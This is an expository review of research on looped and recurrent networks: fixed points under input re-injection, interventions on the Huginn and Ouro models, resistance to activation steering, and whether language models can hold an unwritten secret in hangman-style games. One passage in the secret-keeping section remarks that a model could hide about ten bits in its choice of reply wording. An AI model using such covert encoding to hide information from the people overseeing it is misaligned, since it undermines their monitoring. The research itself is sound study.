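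Recall also helps against errors that build up without outside interference. Networks without it "overthink", meaning that their accuracy falls when they run for too long. On 59×59 mazes, which need many more passes than the training mazes, networks with recall and progressive loss solved 97 per cent, while those without recall solved none. With recall, the features changed less with each pass, as they would near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

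### Why the input pulls the state back

With re-injection, a looped network follows $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$, where $x$ stays the same on every pass. A fixed point $h^*$ satisfies

$$h^* = f(h^*, x).$$

Because $x$ appears in this equation, a different problem generally has a different fixed point. The simplest example is the truck's temperature entry with a thermometer that always shows the same reading:

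$$h_k = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}x.$$

The only fixed point is $h^* = x$, and each pass halves any disturbance. Without re-injection, the loop would have to store $x$ and would preserve any errors in the stored value.

A nonlinear loop without re-injection can do a little better, because it can have several attractors and the input can determine which one it reaches. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) shows that, under a mild technical condition and for almost all weights, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated and the weights determine where they lie, so the input affects only which one the loop reaches. If the loop converges to a stable fixed point, the effect of a small change in the input on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of passes.

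For a loop with recall, let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the hidden state at the fixed point. If all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, Labovich shows that the fixed point varies smoothly with the input:

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

In the one-number example, this is $(1 - \tfrac12)^{-1} \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, so the fixed point moves as far as the input does. Under the same condition, the loop converges to the same fixed point from any nearby starting state.

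The word "locally" matters because Labovich's conditions do not determine how large a disturbance a network can recover from. For example, the cell $h_k = \tanh(2h_{k-1} + x)$, with $x = 0.3$ re-injected on every pass, has stable resting points at about 0.978 and −0.908. If a disturbance moves the cell from 0.978 to anywhere above about −0.31, it returns. If the disturbance moves it below that value, it settles at −0.908 instead, and rereading the input will not bring it back. The maze networks' recovery from a complete swap is therefore a stronger result than the theory alone would predict.

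Recall doesn't guarantee a stable fixed point either. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, and some designs with recall never converged. Normalisation, which rescales the state after each step, helped. The best models with normalisation beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. No model without recall solved any of the 512-bit prefix sums.

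### How far language models reach fixed points

Blayney and colleagues measured how quickly four looped language models approach the state they are in after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model with a loop added after its original training converged rapidly. Ouro, which does not re-inject the input, kept drifting. In the converging models, the state still changes from layer to layer within a pass, but it repeats the same cycle on every pass.

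Since these models differ in many ways, Blayney and colleagues also compared designs using untrained 12-layer networks with random weights. Every design without re-injection was unstable. Most designs with re-injection were stable, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was not. This is partly because an ordinary transformer loop without re-injection adds its changes to the old state and otherwise copies that state forward, as the truck's network copies its destination bit. Re-injection usually passes the old state through a matrix first, which can shrink errors. In the retrofitted Llama, the matrix's largest eigenvalue has an absolute value of 0.48, so errors would roughly halve on each pass if the rest of the update had no effect.

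Tokens converge at different speeds. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a model of 57 million parameters with a random number of passes, eight on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of successive passes fell from 0.39 at the second pass to 0.00054 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The divergence still exceeded 0.001 for 33 per cent of tokens at the seventh pass, 10 per cent at the eighth and 0.1 per cent at the sixteenth. Spaces settled earliest and words latest. An error introduced shortly before the last pass may therefore survive in slow tokens, even if more passes would have removed it.

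Logan's model normally starts from random noise. Starting it from zeros instead changed the average loss by only 0.013 nats, which suggests the starting state hardly matters. This is weaker evidence than a two-copy test, because the two evaluations used different amounts of text and equal average losses do not prove equal hidden states. Logan also trained only one model of this size.

A memory-saving shortcut provides a test of recovery in larger models. In each pass, a looped transformer's attention layers normally read what earlier tokens stored during the same pass. The shortcut keeps only what each earlier token stored in its final pass. Early passes then receive different context than in training, but a model whose states reliably settle should still perform well. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortcut barely changes Huginn's accuracy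 on school mathematics problems, while Ouro's collapses.

Re-injection alone does not explain this difference. Huang and colleagues trained their own models, of up to 1.6 billion parameters, with re-injection. For a model of the largest size that always trained with five passes, the shortcut reduced accuracy on the same problems from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. A model of the same size that trained with a varying number of passes scored 47.6 per cent with the shortcut. Varying the depth trains a model to produce good answers from states at many stages of convergence, much as progressive loss does for mazes.

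The old state can also interfere with the input. In one common design, the next pass starts from $Mh + q$, where $q$ is the re-injected input and $Mh$ is what remains of the old state. If $Mh$ contains a component of $-q$, it cancels the input. Huang and colleagues removed the component of $Mh$ along $q$ before adding $q$, so every pass receives the input at full strength. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3 to 1.4 per cent compared with the best existing method. This small gain suggests that cancellation was not a severe problem in these models.

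### Stored or recomputed? Ouro and Huginn

When a state stays the same for many passes, the loop may be storing an earlier result or recomputing it on each pass. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, intervened in Ouro and Huginn to find out which.

The experiments use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in earlier work on ordinary transformers. The lens averages the Jacobian of a later state with respect to one layer's state over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying a state by this average matrix and then applying the model's output layer ranks the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. The lens also assigns each word a direction in the hidden state, which researchers can remove or swap for another word's direction.

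Looped models reuse their layers, so Wang and Reid treated each use of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers, for a total of 68. They compared these models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

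One prompt given to Ouro asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, it showed "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt, and it remained in the later loops. The average linear map from the second loop to the third did not preserve "Italy", although it preserved a good part of the state's overall size. Ouro's training rewards a correct prediction of the next word at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop rebuilds the concept from that form.

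Interventions support this account. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid swapped one concept in the hidden state for another and counted how often the model's answer changed to match. The answer changed in 38 per cent of trials when they kept the swap in place through loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21 per cent when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the unsuccessful loop-2 trials, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Swapping only in loop 4 worked in 25 per cent of trials. No later loop could have undone that swap, but the original answer was already well established by then.

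Wang and Reid also deleted directions from the hidden state and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. The early deletions affected only loop 2 in Ouro and, in Huginn, a group of passes followed by several more.

| Deletion | Ouro: answers kept | Huginn: answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, early only | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |
| One concept, throughout | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
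| Ten main directions, early only | 6 of 42 | 27 of 28 |
| Ten main directions, throughout | 0 of 42 | 1 of 28 |
| Ten random directions, throughout | 37 of 42 | 26 of 28 |

"Throughout" means in every loop or pass where Wang and Reid intervened. The ten main directions are those with which the lens best reconstructs the state. Both models recovered when one concept was deleted early, but only Huginn recovered when ten directions were deleted early. Re-injection is a natural explanation for this difference. Huginn receives an undamaged encoding of the whole prompt on the next pass. Ouro can rebuild "Italy" only from what the rest of its hidden state still contains about the prompt, and deleting ten directions destroys much of that.

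When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable from its hidden state by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all sixteen. To test whether the state was storing the answer, Wang and Reid disturbed the re-injected input but not the state.

The researchers first weakened the input. With the input at 75 per cent of its normal strength, the model still gave its usual next word for at least seven of eight prompts. At 25 per cent or less, it did so for none, even when they weakened the input only during the last four passes. When they removed the input from the eighth pass on, the correct answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 in one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level.

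The second test replaced the re-injected input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 configurations, the final answer switched to the new prompt's answer, even when the replacement came as late as the twelfth pass. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked close to first within about four. The maze experiment had instead changed the features and kept the problem the same, but in both experiments the outcome depended on the input rather than the existing state.

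Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its content from the input and has a memory of only about two passes. The replacement test is stronger evidence than the missing-input test because both of its inputs are ordinary prompts. Huginn was never trained without an input, so its failure when the input is missing may partly reflect a malfunction rather than forgetting. But the replacement test shows only that a new input overwrites the old content, not how long that content would last without a new input to overwrite it.

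Wang and Reid warn that the comparison between the models also has limits. Huginn and Ouro differ in re-injection, in whether training grades every loop, and in the rest of their training, so Huginn's behaviour cannot be attributed to any single difference. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without re-injection, as the maze experiment did on a small scale. Ouro's pattern does not depend on one particular training stage, since a version with further training on reasoning behaved almost identically.

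Another limitation is that the lens detects only content that influences the next word, so it may miss a concept that the model holds for later use. The findings about rebuilding therefore apply to content in active use.

### Recovery while the disturbance continues

Ordinary language models can sometimes return to their task as well. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while pushing their activations toward an unrelated topic. They applied the push at one layer for every token the model generated. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and graded them. The researchers set the strength of the push so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

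In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while its hidden states were pushed toward the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, although the second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

This model restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers and did better than its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved on theirs in less than 1 per cent. When the hidden states were not disturbed, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues call the behaviour endogenous steering resistance. Their measure misses any recovery that is not explicit in the answer, and they cannot tell whether the difference between models comes from size, design or training.

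Reading its own irrelevant text can make the model restart its answer, even without detecting the push. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of such answers and let the same model continue them without the push. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under the push. About 95 per cent of these restarts succeeded, compared with about half under the push.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The first few relevant sentences may simply make more relevant text likely. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions for 447 episodes, all with the push still active, and scored the relevance of the text that followed.

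| Text before the scored passage | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matched length, written without the push | 30.4 |
| The model's own answer up to its correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text raised the score by about 22 points and the natural correction raised it by about 46, so relevant text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the specific wording of the correction may help more than other relevant text, or that correcting itself activates further mechanisms in the model. Selection may also contribute, because they count an episode as steering resistance only if the last attempt was better than the first. The natural corrections had therefore already succeeded, whereas the continuations in the other two conditions were new.

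This recovery differs from recovery inside a loop. The maze networks were disturbed once and then had undisturbed passes in which to remove the disturbance. Here, the language model's activations are pushed again at every token, and even a stable loop cannot fully remove a constant push. For example, if 1 is added on every pass to the one-number loop $h_k = \tfrac12 h_{k-1} + \tfrac12 x$, the state settles at $x + 2$ instead of $x$. Similarly, the language model improves its answer while the influence on its activations remains.

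A loop corrects its hidden state before the model emits a token. Llama-3.3-70B has no loop, and it restarts only after writing irrelevant text, which its attention layers can read alongside the original question. The push acts on generated tokens, so the stored entries for the question are presumably undamaged. Adding a reminder to the prompt, telling the model to stop and return to the subject when it notices itself drifting, raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

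### What rereading cannot restore

In all these recoveries, the network returns to something the prompt implies. The maze network returns to the solution of the maze it is rereading, Huginn to the answer for its current input, and Llama to the user's question. The prompt need not state this content directly. Inferring "Italy" from the boot riddle also requires geographical knowledge in the model's weights, so what a loop can rebuild depends on both the prompt and the weights.

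Rereading makes the hidden state agree with the input, including any mistakes in the input. Bansal and colleagues moved the end point of a maze after the network had solved it, and the network soon produced the solution to the altered maze. It would have done the same if an error had changed the maze.

In a stable loop, the process that removes damage from the hidden state also removes added content that neither the prompt nor the weights imply. Two nearby states that differ only in this content converge to the same fixed point. For example, Huginn starts from a random state, and the differences between random starts disappear as the loop converges. This convergence makes it difficult to edit a model's state.

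Wang and Reid injected the direction of a concept that the model had not been computing and checked whether the model would then name it. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts came within the top 100 candidate words at any injection strength. This is only weak evidence that rereading the prompt removes foreign content, because Qwen, which has no loop, also failed. In Ouro, 31 per cent of the injected concepts became the top candidate. Wang and Reid link this success to Ouro's training, which scores the model's output after every loop.

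Existing content was much easier to redirect. When Wang and Reid replaced a word that Huginn was about to produce with another, the new word was among the model's top five candidates in 124 of 126 trials. Such a replacement only has to last until the output. To survive many further passes, foreign content would have to be stored in a part of the hidden state that the loop copies forward without correcting.

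## Information with no observable correlate in the inputs

Rereading the input can repair a hidden state only where the input carries information about the state's content. Whether a variable has such an observable correlate is a probabilistic question, and the answer can depend on which part of the input is considered, what else an observer knows, and what the network can do.

### An exact definition

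Let $V$ be a variable at step $t$, and let $K$ be everything else that an observer knows by then, including how the world behaves. $V$ has no observable correlate in the next $k$ inputs if, for any two values $v$ and $v'$ that $K$ leaves possible,

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}\mid v, K) = P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}\mid v', K).$$

Such inputs do not change the probability of any value. The same was true in the fixed-bit example when the reports were right only half the time. The inputs may still be very informative about something else, such as the temperature.

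The condition applies to the $k$ inputs jointly. Suppose two beacons along the road each send a random bit, and the bits agree if the truck is going south and differ if it is going north. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either destination, but the two bits together determine the destination. The stretch of $k$ inputs must also be long enough to include late evidence, such as warmer readings when the truck arrives at the southern depot.

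Whether an input carries information about the destination can depend on what other information the network has. Suppose a beacon sends the destination bit, flipped whenever a secret random bit is 1. Without the secret bit, the signal is a fair coin flip whatever the destination, but a network that has the secret bit can compute the destination from the signal. Conversely, if the destination affects the thermometer only through the weather outside, the thermometer adds no information about the destination when the network already receives the outside temperature.

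If the network can act, the probabilities also depend on its actions. For example, it might be able to radio the dispatcher, whose reply would depend on the destination. The definition must therefore specify a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a variable is unobservable only if the equation holds for every policy the network could follow.

Acting can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose the network steers the truck by its stored bit, and a fault changes the bit from north to south. The truck drives south and the readings get warmer. They match the faulty bit because that bit determined the truck's direction.

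### Testing the cases

One can test a variable by imagining two runs that differ only in its value and comparing the inputs that follow. The table gives the results for six kinds of variable.

| Variable | Do recent inputs recover it? | Does a full input log recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cue that appears once | No | Yes |
| A choice made by internal randomness | No | No, unless the log includes the random draws |
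| The starting state | No | No |
| A fact the network could ask about | Only after it asks | Only if it has asked |
| A variable with a weak effect | Hardly | Yes, if the log is long enough |
| A variable with an intricate effect | No | In principle, but not with feasible computing |

The truck's destination and the treasure's location in the maze of Lambrechts and colleagues are both cues of the first kind. How useful a log is depends on whether it goes back far enough.

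As an example of the second kind, suppose the truck's network picks one of two equally good routes at random and stores its choice. The inputs up to that point are the same for both routes, so even a perfect input log cannot show which one the network picked. No fact about the world could make the stored choice wrong either, so a fault that flips it matters only if something depends on the network keeping its original choice.

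The log doesn't reveal the starting state either, as in the example of the cell with $w = 2$ and an endless log of zeros. This is still true in a network that forgets its starting state, but there, computing the current state doesn't require knowing the starting one.

The network can easily recover a fact by querying for it, if such a query is available. But when a fault flips the destination bit, nothing in the inputs indicates the error, so nothing prompts a query. Querying the dispatcher every hour would repair the bit without first having to detect the fault.

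When an effect is weak, the equation holds only approximately. Suppose the destination shifts the average reading by 0.01 degrees, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. An ideal observer who initially considers both destinations equally likely needs about 108,000 readings to guess correctly 95 per cent of the time, or 75 days at one reading a minute. With only the last hour of readings, the observer would be right 51.5 per cent of the time. The destination has an observable correlate, but the truck will arrive long before there are enough readings to identify the destination reliably.

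If the beacon's secret random bits are replaced with a stream that a good cryptographic generator computes from a secret 128-bit key, a long enough log almost certainly fits only one combination of key and destination, so it determines the destination. Trying every key at a trillion keys per second would take about $10^{19}$ years. The strict definition counts this as an observable correlate, even though the signals are effectively random to any real network.

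### No place for an unwritten choice

Language models provide a test of the second kind of variable, because people often ask them to choose something in secret. In the standard chat format, the lasting record is the transcript. A model also stores attention entries for earlier tokens, but it computes these from the transcript and its weights, so they are the same in any two runs with the same text. Randomness enters when the model samples tokens, which then become part of the transcript.

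*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) analyzes a model told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches this point has the same transcript and therefore the same model state, so the choice cannot be option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. If the model later names different options in different runs, the difference comes from sampling the later answer.

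*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq et al., 2026) turns a similar observation into an impossibility theorem. The theorem covers agents whose replies depend only on the public conversation, in games where the agent must fix a secret and answer by strict rules. Suppose two words still fit the conversation and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The rules require a different reply for each word, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply has the same probabilities and cannot always be correct for both words.

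The theorem as stated is too strong. Its definition of consistency requires only that all replies fit some fixed secret, so an agent that always chooses "planet" as its secret word meets it. The agent's replies can follow from its weights and the public conversation, while other words still fit the board as far as the player can tell. The agent could even vary its word by computing it from the exact wording of the player's first message. The proof rules out only a secret that differs between two games with the same conversation so far.

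Sampled words offer a partial way around this. Once a model draws six blanks in hangman, the word must have six letters, and each answer about a letter narrows the choice further. A model could also encode its choice in the wording of a reply. Picking one of 1,000 equally natural openings could record about ten bits without players noticing, but anyone who knew the code could read the secret from the public text.

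### The hangman experiment

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models hold on to one secret by having them host Hangman against a rule-based player. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the others and had not leaked the secret beforehand. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms.

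The experiments used two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3, with 50 runs for each combination of game, model and memory design. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates across the four models.

| What the model can use from earlier turns | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of four retrieval systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
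| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and private notes, rewritten after each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval systems store and look up pieces of the dialogue. In Hangman, they returned items such as the letters the player had guessed, but never the secret word, because it did not appear in the dialogue. The private notes contained the word and were usually under 100 tokens long. Keeping all the reasoning also worked, but took about ten times as much space.

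Low scores can have causes other than a missing memory. Qwen3-32B scored only 16 to 18 per cent on diagnosis even with its full reasoning or rewritten notes, and without them it often failed by revealing the illness during the conversation. Some passes may also have occurred without a stored choice, because a model that picks the same answer in every branch can look as though it remembers one. The models strongly favoured certain answers. GPT-OSS-120B chose "planet" more than any other word, and sarcoidosis was a frequent choice of illness.

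When they failed at Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words, while the smaller GPT-OSS typically denied all of them, including the one it had revealed in the other branch. Whether the fork came after two turns or as many as eight made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B passed 8 to 18 per cent of the time without private memory and 96 to 98 per cent with notes.

In a November 2025 demonstration with commercial chatbots, Gemini 3 lost track of the secret word in a word-guessing game. According to the summary of its reasoning, it chose "GALAXY", and it displayed six blanks. When the player asked for an A, the secret word in its new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and it replied that there was no A. The new word still had six letters because the blanks were on the board.

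### Sums, contradictions and a magic trick

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a hidden choice without asking the model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, inserted a fixed reply saying that the model had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. In separate trials they asked about 2, 3 and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model chooses a number $X$ before the question and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

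$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(X = i) = 1.$$

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, meaning that they answered "no" for almost every number. These models had not stored a number that they would truthfully confirm.

A sum near 1 is much weaker evidence. A model that answers "yes" at random one time in ten will have such a sum without choosing a number, and so will a model that favours the same number in every trial. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range ran only to 3 and 0.08 when it ran to 20. At a low sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely word almost every time, this version confirmed the number 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials and had a sum of 0.985. That is close to what the agent that always plays "planet" would produce.

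In a second test, Huang and colleagues asked two models to think of an object, then asked up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. A trial stopped early if no object on a list of 60 fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never completed all 250 in 200 trials. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed all 250 in 13.5 per cent of trials.

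Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the missing hidden object, but their control experiments suggest another cause as well. When they gave GPT-4o the object at every step, along with the correct rankings of all objects, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 trials. Forgetting an unwritten choice can't explain those failures. Most of the difficulty seems to come from having to make hundreds of comparisons without a mistake.

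The third test is a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, duplicate the list, move and remove items, and set one number aside. The rules guarantee that the last remaining number equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, the models succeeded in at most 26 per cent of 150 trials. Among reasoning models, o3-mini reached 96.7 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 100 per cent.

These successes do not require an early choice either. The intermediate replies came from a script, so a reasoning model could invent four numbers at the final question and work through all the steps at once. The trick works for any numbers, so it tests whether a model can carry out the procedure in writing, as Huang and colleagues also conclude. A perfect score does not show whether the model had chosen any number before the last turn.

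### Did the secret drift, or was there none?

Researchers disagree about what questioning a model can reveal in a similar game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with objects, even though the sampling temperature was zero and they found no contradictions in its public answers. Luo and colleagues interpreted these changes as drift in the model's internal belief.

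Shkolnikov objects that the probing question is itself new text, so the answer shows which item the model favours after reading it and does not necessarily reflect an earlier choice. In experiments with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, models that had only been told to choose gave changing answers much like those Luo and colleagues found. When the context instead contained a sentence fixing the secret choice, the models gave that choice about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When Shkolnikov sampled an option and wrote it into the history, the models' later answers matched it in about 99 per cent of branches.

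These results favour Shkolnikov's reading, since the same models kept a secret reliably once the text contained one. Both sides agree that a model does not choose a number by stating "I have chosen a number". A model can still learn to answer more consistently without storing an answer. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its answers to later probes close to its first, and its answer then changed on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent. In effect, the model learned to reach the same preferred answer as the transcript grew.

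### Private text

The experiments with discarded reasoning used a format that developers have since changed. According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6, these models by default make reasoning from all earlier turns available to later ones, whereas earlier models kept only the current turn's reasoning. When a developer's own software manages the conversation, it receives the reasoning and sends it back in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude models, which can use their earlier reasoning if the developer's code sends it back unchanged.

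A model in such a system can commit to a secret word by writing it in its reasoning. The word then belongs with the cues that appear once, because it is in the complete log but not in the public conversation. The model still has the word only if that part of the log reaches it. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the system drops the reasoning that Opus cannot read, so Opus answers without it. If the conversation switches back, Fable can read that reasoning again if the developer's code has kept it.

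Huang and colleagues suggest testing whether recurrent architectures are better at holding choices that are not written in the transcript. Recurrence alone would not be enough to hold a choice that differs between runs. A Gated DeltaNet layer computes its running memory from the transcript's tokens by a fixed rule, so identical transcripts produce identical states, apart from rounding. A random draw would have to enter the hidden state directly and persist there. Huginn starts from a random state, but its loop erases the differences between starts.

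### A network that switches on noise

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. In these networks, random draws shape a lasting hidden state. In the simplest case, the hidden Markov model has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching between them at each step, so it stays in each for 20 steps on average. One state almost always produces the symbol 1 and the other the symbol 3.

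The network receives no information about which state to be in. Its only input is a fresh vector of Gaussian noise at every step:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The networks that Torre and colleagues analysed most closely had 150 units and 100 noise inputs. A readout turns the hidden state into probabilities for three symbols, and the sampled symbol is not fed back into the network.

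Torre and colleagues found that the network had only one resting point when they turned the noise off. With noise, the hidden state travels around a closed orbit, lingering in two slow regions that each favour one symbol and crossing quickly between them. This differs from the mechanism one might expect, in which the network develops a separate attractor for each state and noise occasionally knocks it from one to the other.

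A small circuit starts the crossing. Two groups of about 70 units each accumulate noise. The units within a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Each group also drives three "kick neurons", whose summed input is well below zero while the state is in a slow region. As noise accumulates, the state drifts towards the edge of the region and their summed input approaches zero, the threshold above which ReLU passes a signal. A little more noise in the right direction makes the kick neurons fire, and since they excite one another, they push the state across.

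Torre and colleagues tested where noise affects switching by restarting the network many times from the same hidden state with different noise. From a slow region, some runs crossed to the other side and others stayed. Once a run had passed the region's edge, it crossed almost regardless of later noise. When they silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise to the group that drives them, the state stayed in its region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite region. Interfering with other units left the switching intact.

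The network may not imitate the hidden Markov model exactly. Torre and colleagues describe the alternation as nearly periodic, because noise has to build up before each crossing. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of switching does not depend on how long the current state has lasted.

The region the network occupies has no observable correlate in its later inputs, because each new noise vector is independent of everything before it. Yet those inputs will eventually push the state into the other region, so an input can change a hidden state without being evidence about it. Replaying the network from a record of its starting state and every noise vector identifies its region exactly. The last five vectors alone would usually not be enough, because the network tends to stay in a region for longer than that. If the noise came from inside the network, an ordinary input log would be empty, but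 the output symbols would still reveal the region.

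## How stored information drifts, and when a network can repair it

If later inputs carry no evidence about a stored value and the network cannot reread the input that supplied it, only the network's own dynamics can repair an error in that value. They do so when the value is stored at an attractor, because each update then moves nearby states back towards the attractor.

The cell $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ can store one bit by resting near 0.96 or −0.96 when its input is zero. Suppose it rests at 0.96 with zero input, and a fault pushes it to 0.46 or −0.24.

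| Steps after the fault | Pushed to 0.46 | Pushed to −0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The cell undoes the smaller push within four steps. After the larger push, it settles at −0.96 and stays there. The cell restores the stored value on the same side of zero as the damaged value, even if that is not the original. This also removes evidence of the fault, because an engineer could recognise −0.24 as damage, but −0.96 looks exactly like a correctly stored bit. An entry that only copies itself, like the truck's destination, would keep either damaged value unchanged.

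Groups of neurons that hold a short-term memory can fail in the same way. According to *Spontaneous Activity Induced by Gaussian Noise in the Network-Organized FitzHugh-Nagumo Model*, Inagaki and colleagues found that perturbations occasionally switched a population's activity to the other endpoint.

Repair makes lasting errors rarer but does not rule them out. Suppose the truck's network stored three copies of the destination bit and set all three to the majority value every minute. If each copy flips with probability 1 in 1,000 per minute, the stored destination has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong after 1,000 minutes, compared with 43 per cent for a single copy. The remaining failures occur when two copies flip in the same minute, because the majority vote then overwrites the one correct copy.

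### Robust storage makes learning harder

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied this kind of cell as the simplest network that might store a bit indefinitely despite noise. For any weight $w$ above 1, inputs that stay below a critical size cannot change the sign of the stored value, however long they last. The critical size is about 0.53 for $w = 2$ and 1.30 for $w = 3$. A single pulse must be much larger to flip the sign, because the effect of a steady input accumulates over many steps.

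The difficulty is in training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to the derivative of the final error with respect to that weight. For a value stored $t$ steps ago, this derivative contains the factor

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_0} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} 2\,(1 - h_k^2).$$

At the resting points, each term of the product is about 0.17, so after ten steps the product is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. This is also the fraction of a small error in $h_0$ that remains after ten steps. If a cell repairs errors quickly, training therefore gets almost no information about what the cell should have stored ten steps earlier.

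Bengio and colleagues prove that, in networks of any size, the derivative of the state with respect to early states converges to zero while the state stays in the region where the dynamics reliably pull it towards one attractor. Outside that region the derivative need not vanish, but small disturbances can grow exponentially and carry the state to the wrong attractor. A larger change in the weights might still send the state to a better attractor, but the gradient does not reflect this.

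In one experiment, a single cell was trained to classify 20-step sequences into two classes. Only the first three inputs carried information, and the rest were noise. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and longer sequences made success much rarer. Simulated annealing, a gradient-free random search, performed well on all the test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

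One partial remedy is to reduce the number of factors in the product. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, gave some units slower time scales, so fewer updates separated an early event from the final answer. Adding time scales reduced the classification error on sequences of up to 100 steps. Bengio and colleagues mention beginning with short sequences as another remedy. Their networks then quickly settled into the right region.

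### Values on a continuum

A bit needs only two attractors, but a remembered angle or distance can take any value, and each value needs its own resting point. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, examine networks with a continuous line or ring of resting points. Such a continuous attractor pulls in nearby states but exerts no force along itself. Their simplest example has two units in continuous time:

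$$\dot h_1 = -h_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_2), \qquad \dot h_2 = -h_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1).$$

Every pair of positive numbers that add up to 1 is a resting point, so the network can store a value between 0 and 1 as $h_1$. Suppose it stores 0.3, in the state (0.3, 0.7), and a fault moves the state to (0.5, 0.7). The sum of the two numbers returns to 1, but their difference stays at −0.2, so the network settles at (0.4, 0.6). This repairs half of the error in $h_1$, but the stored value is now 0.4 instead of 0.3.

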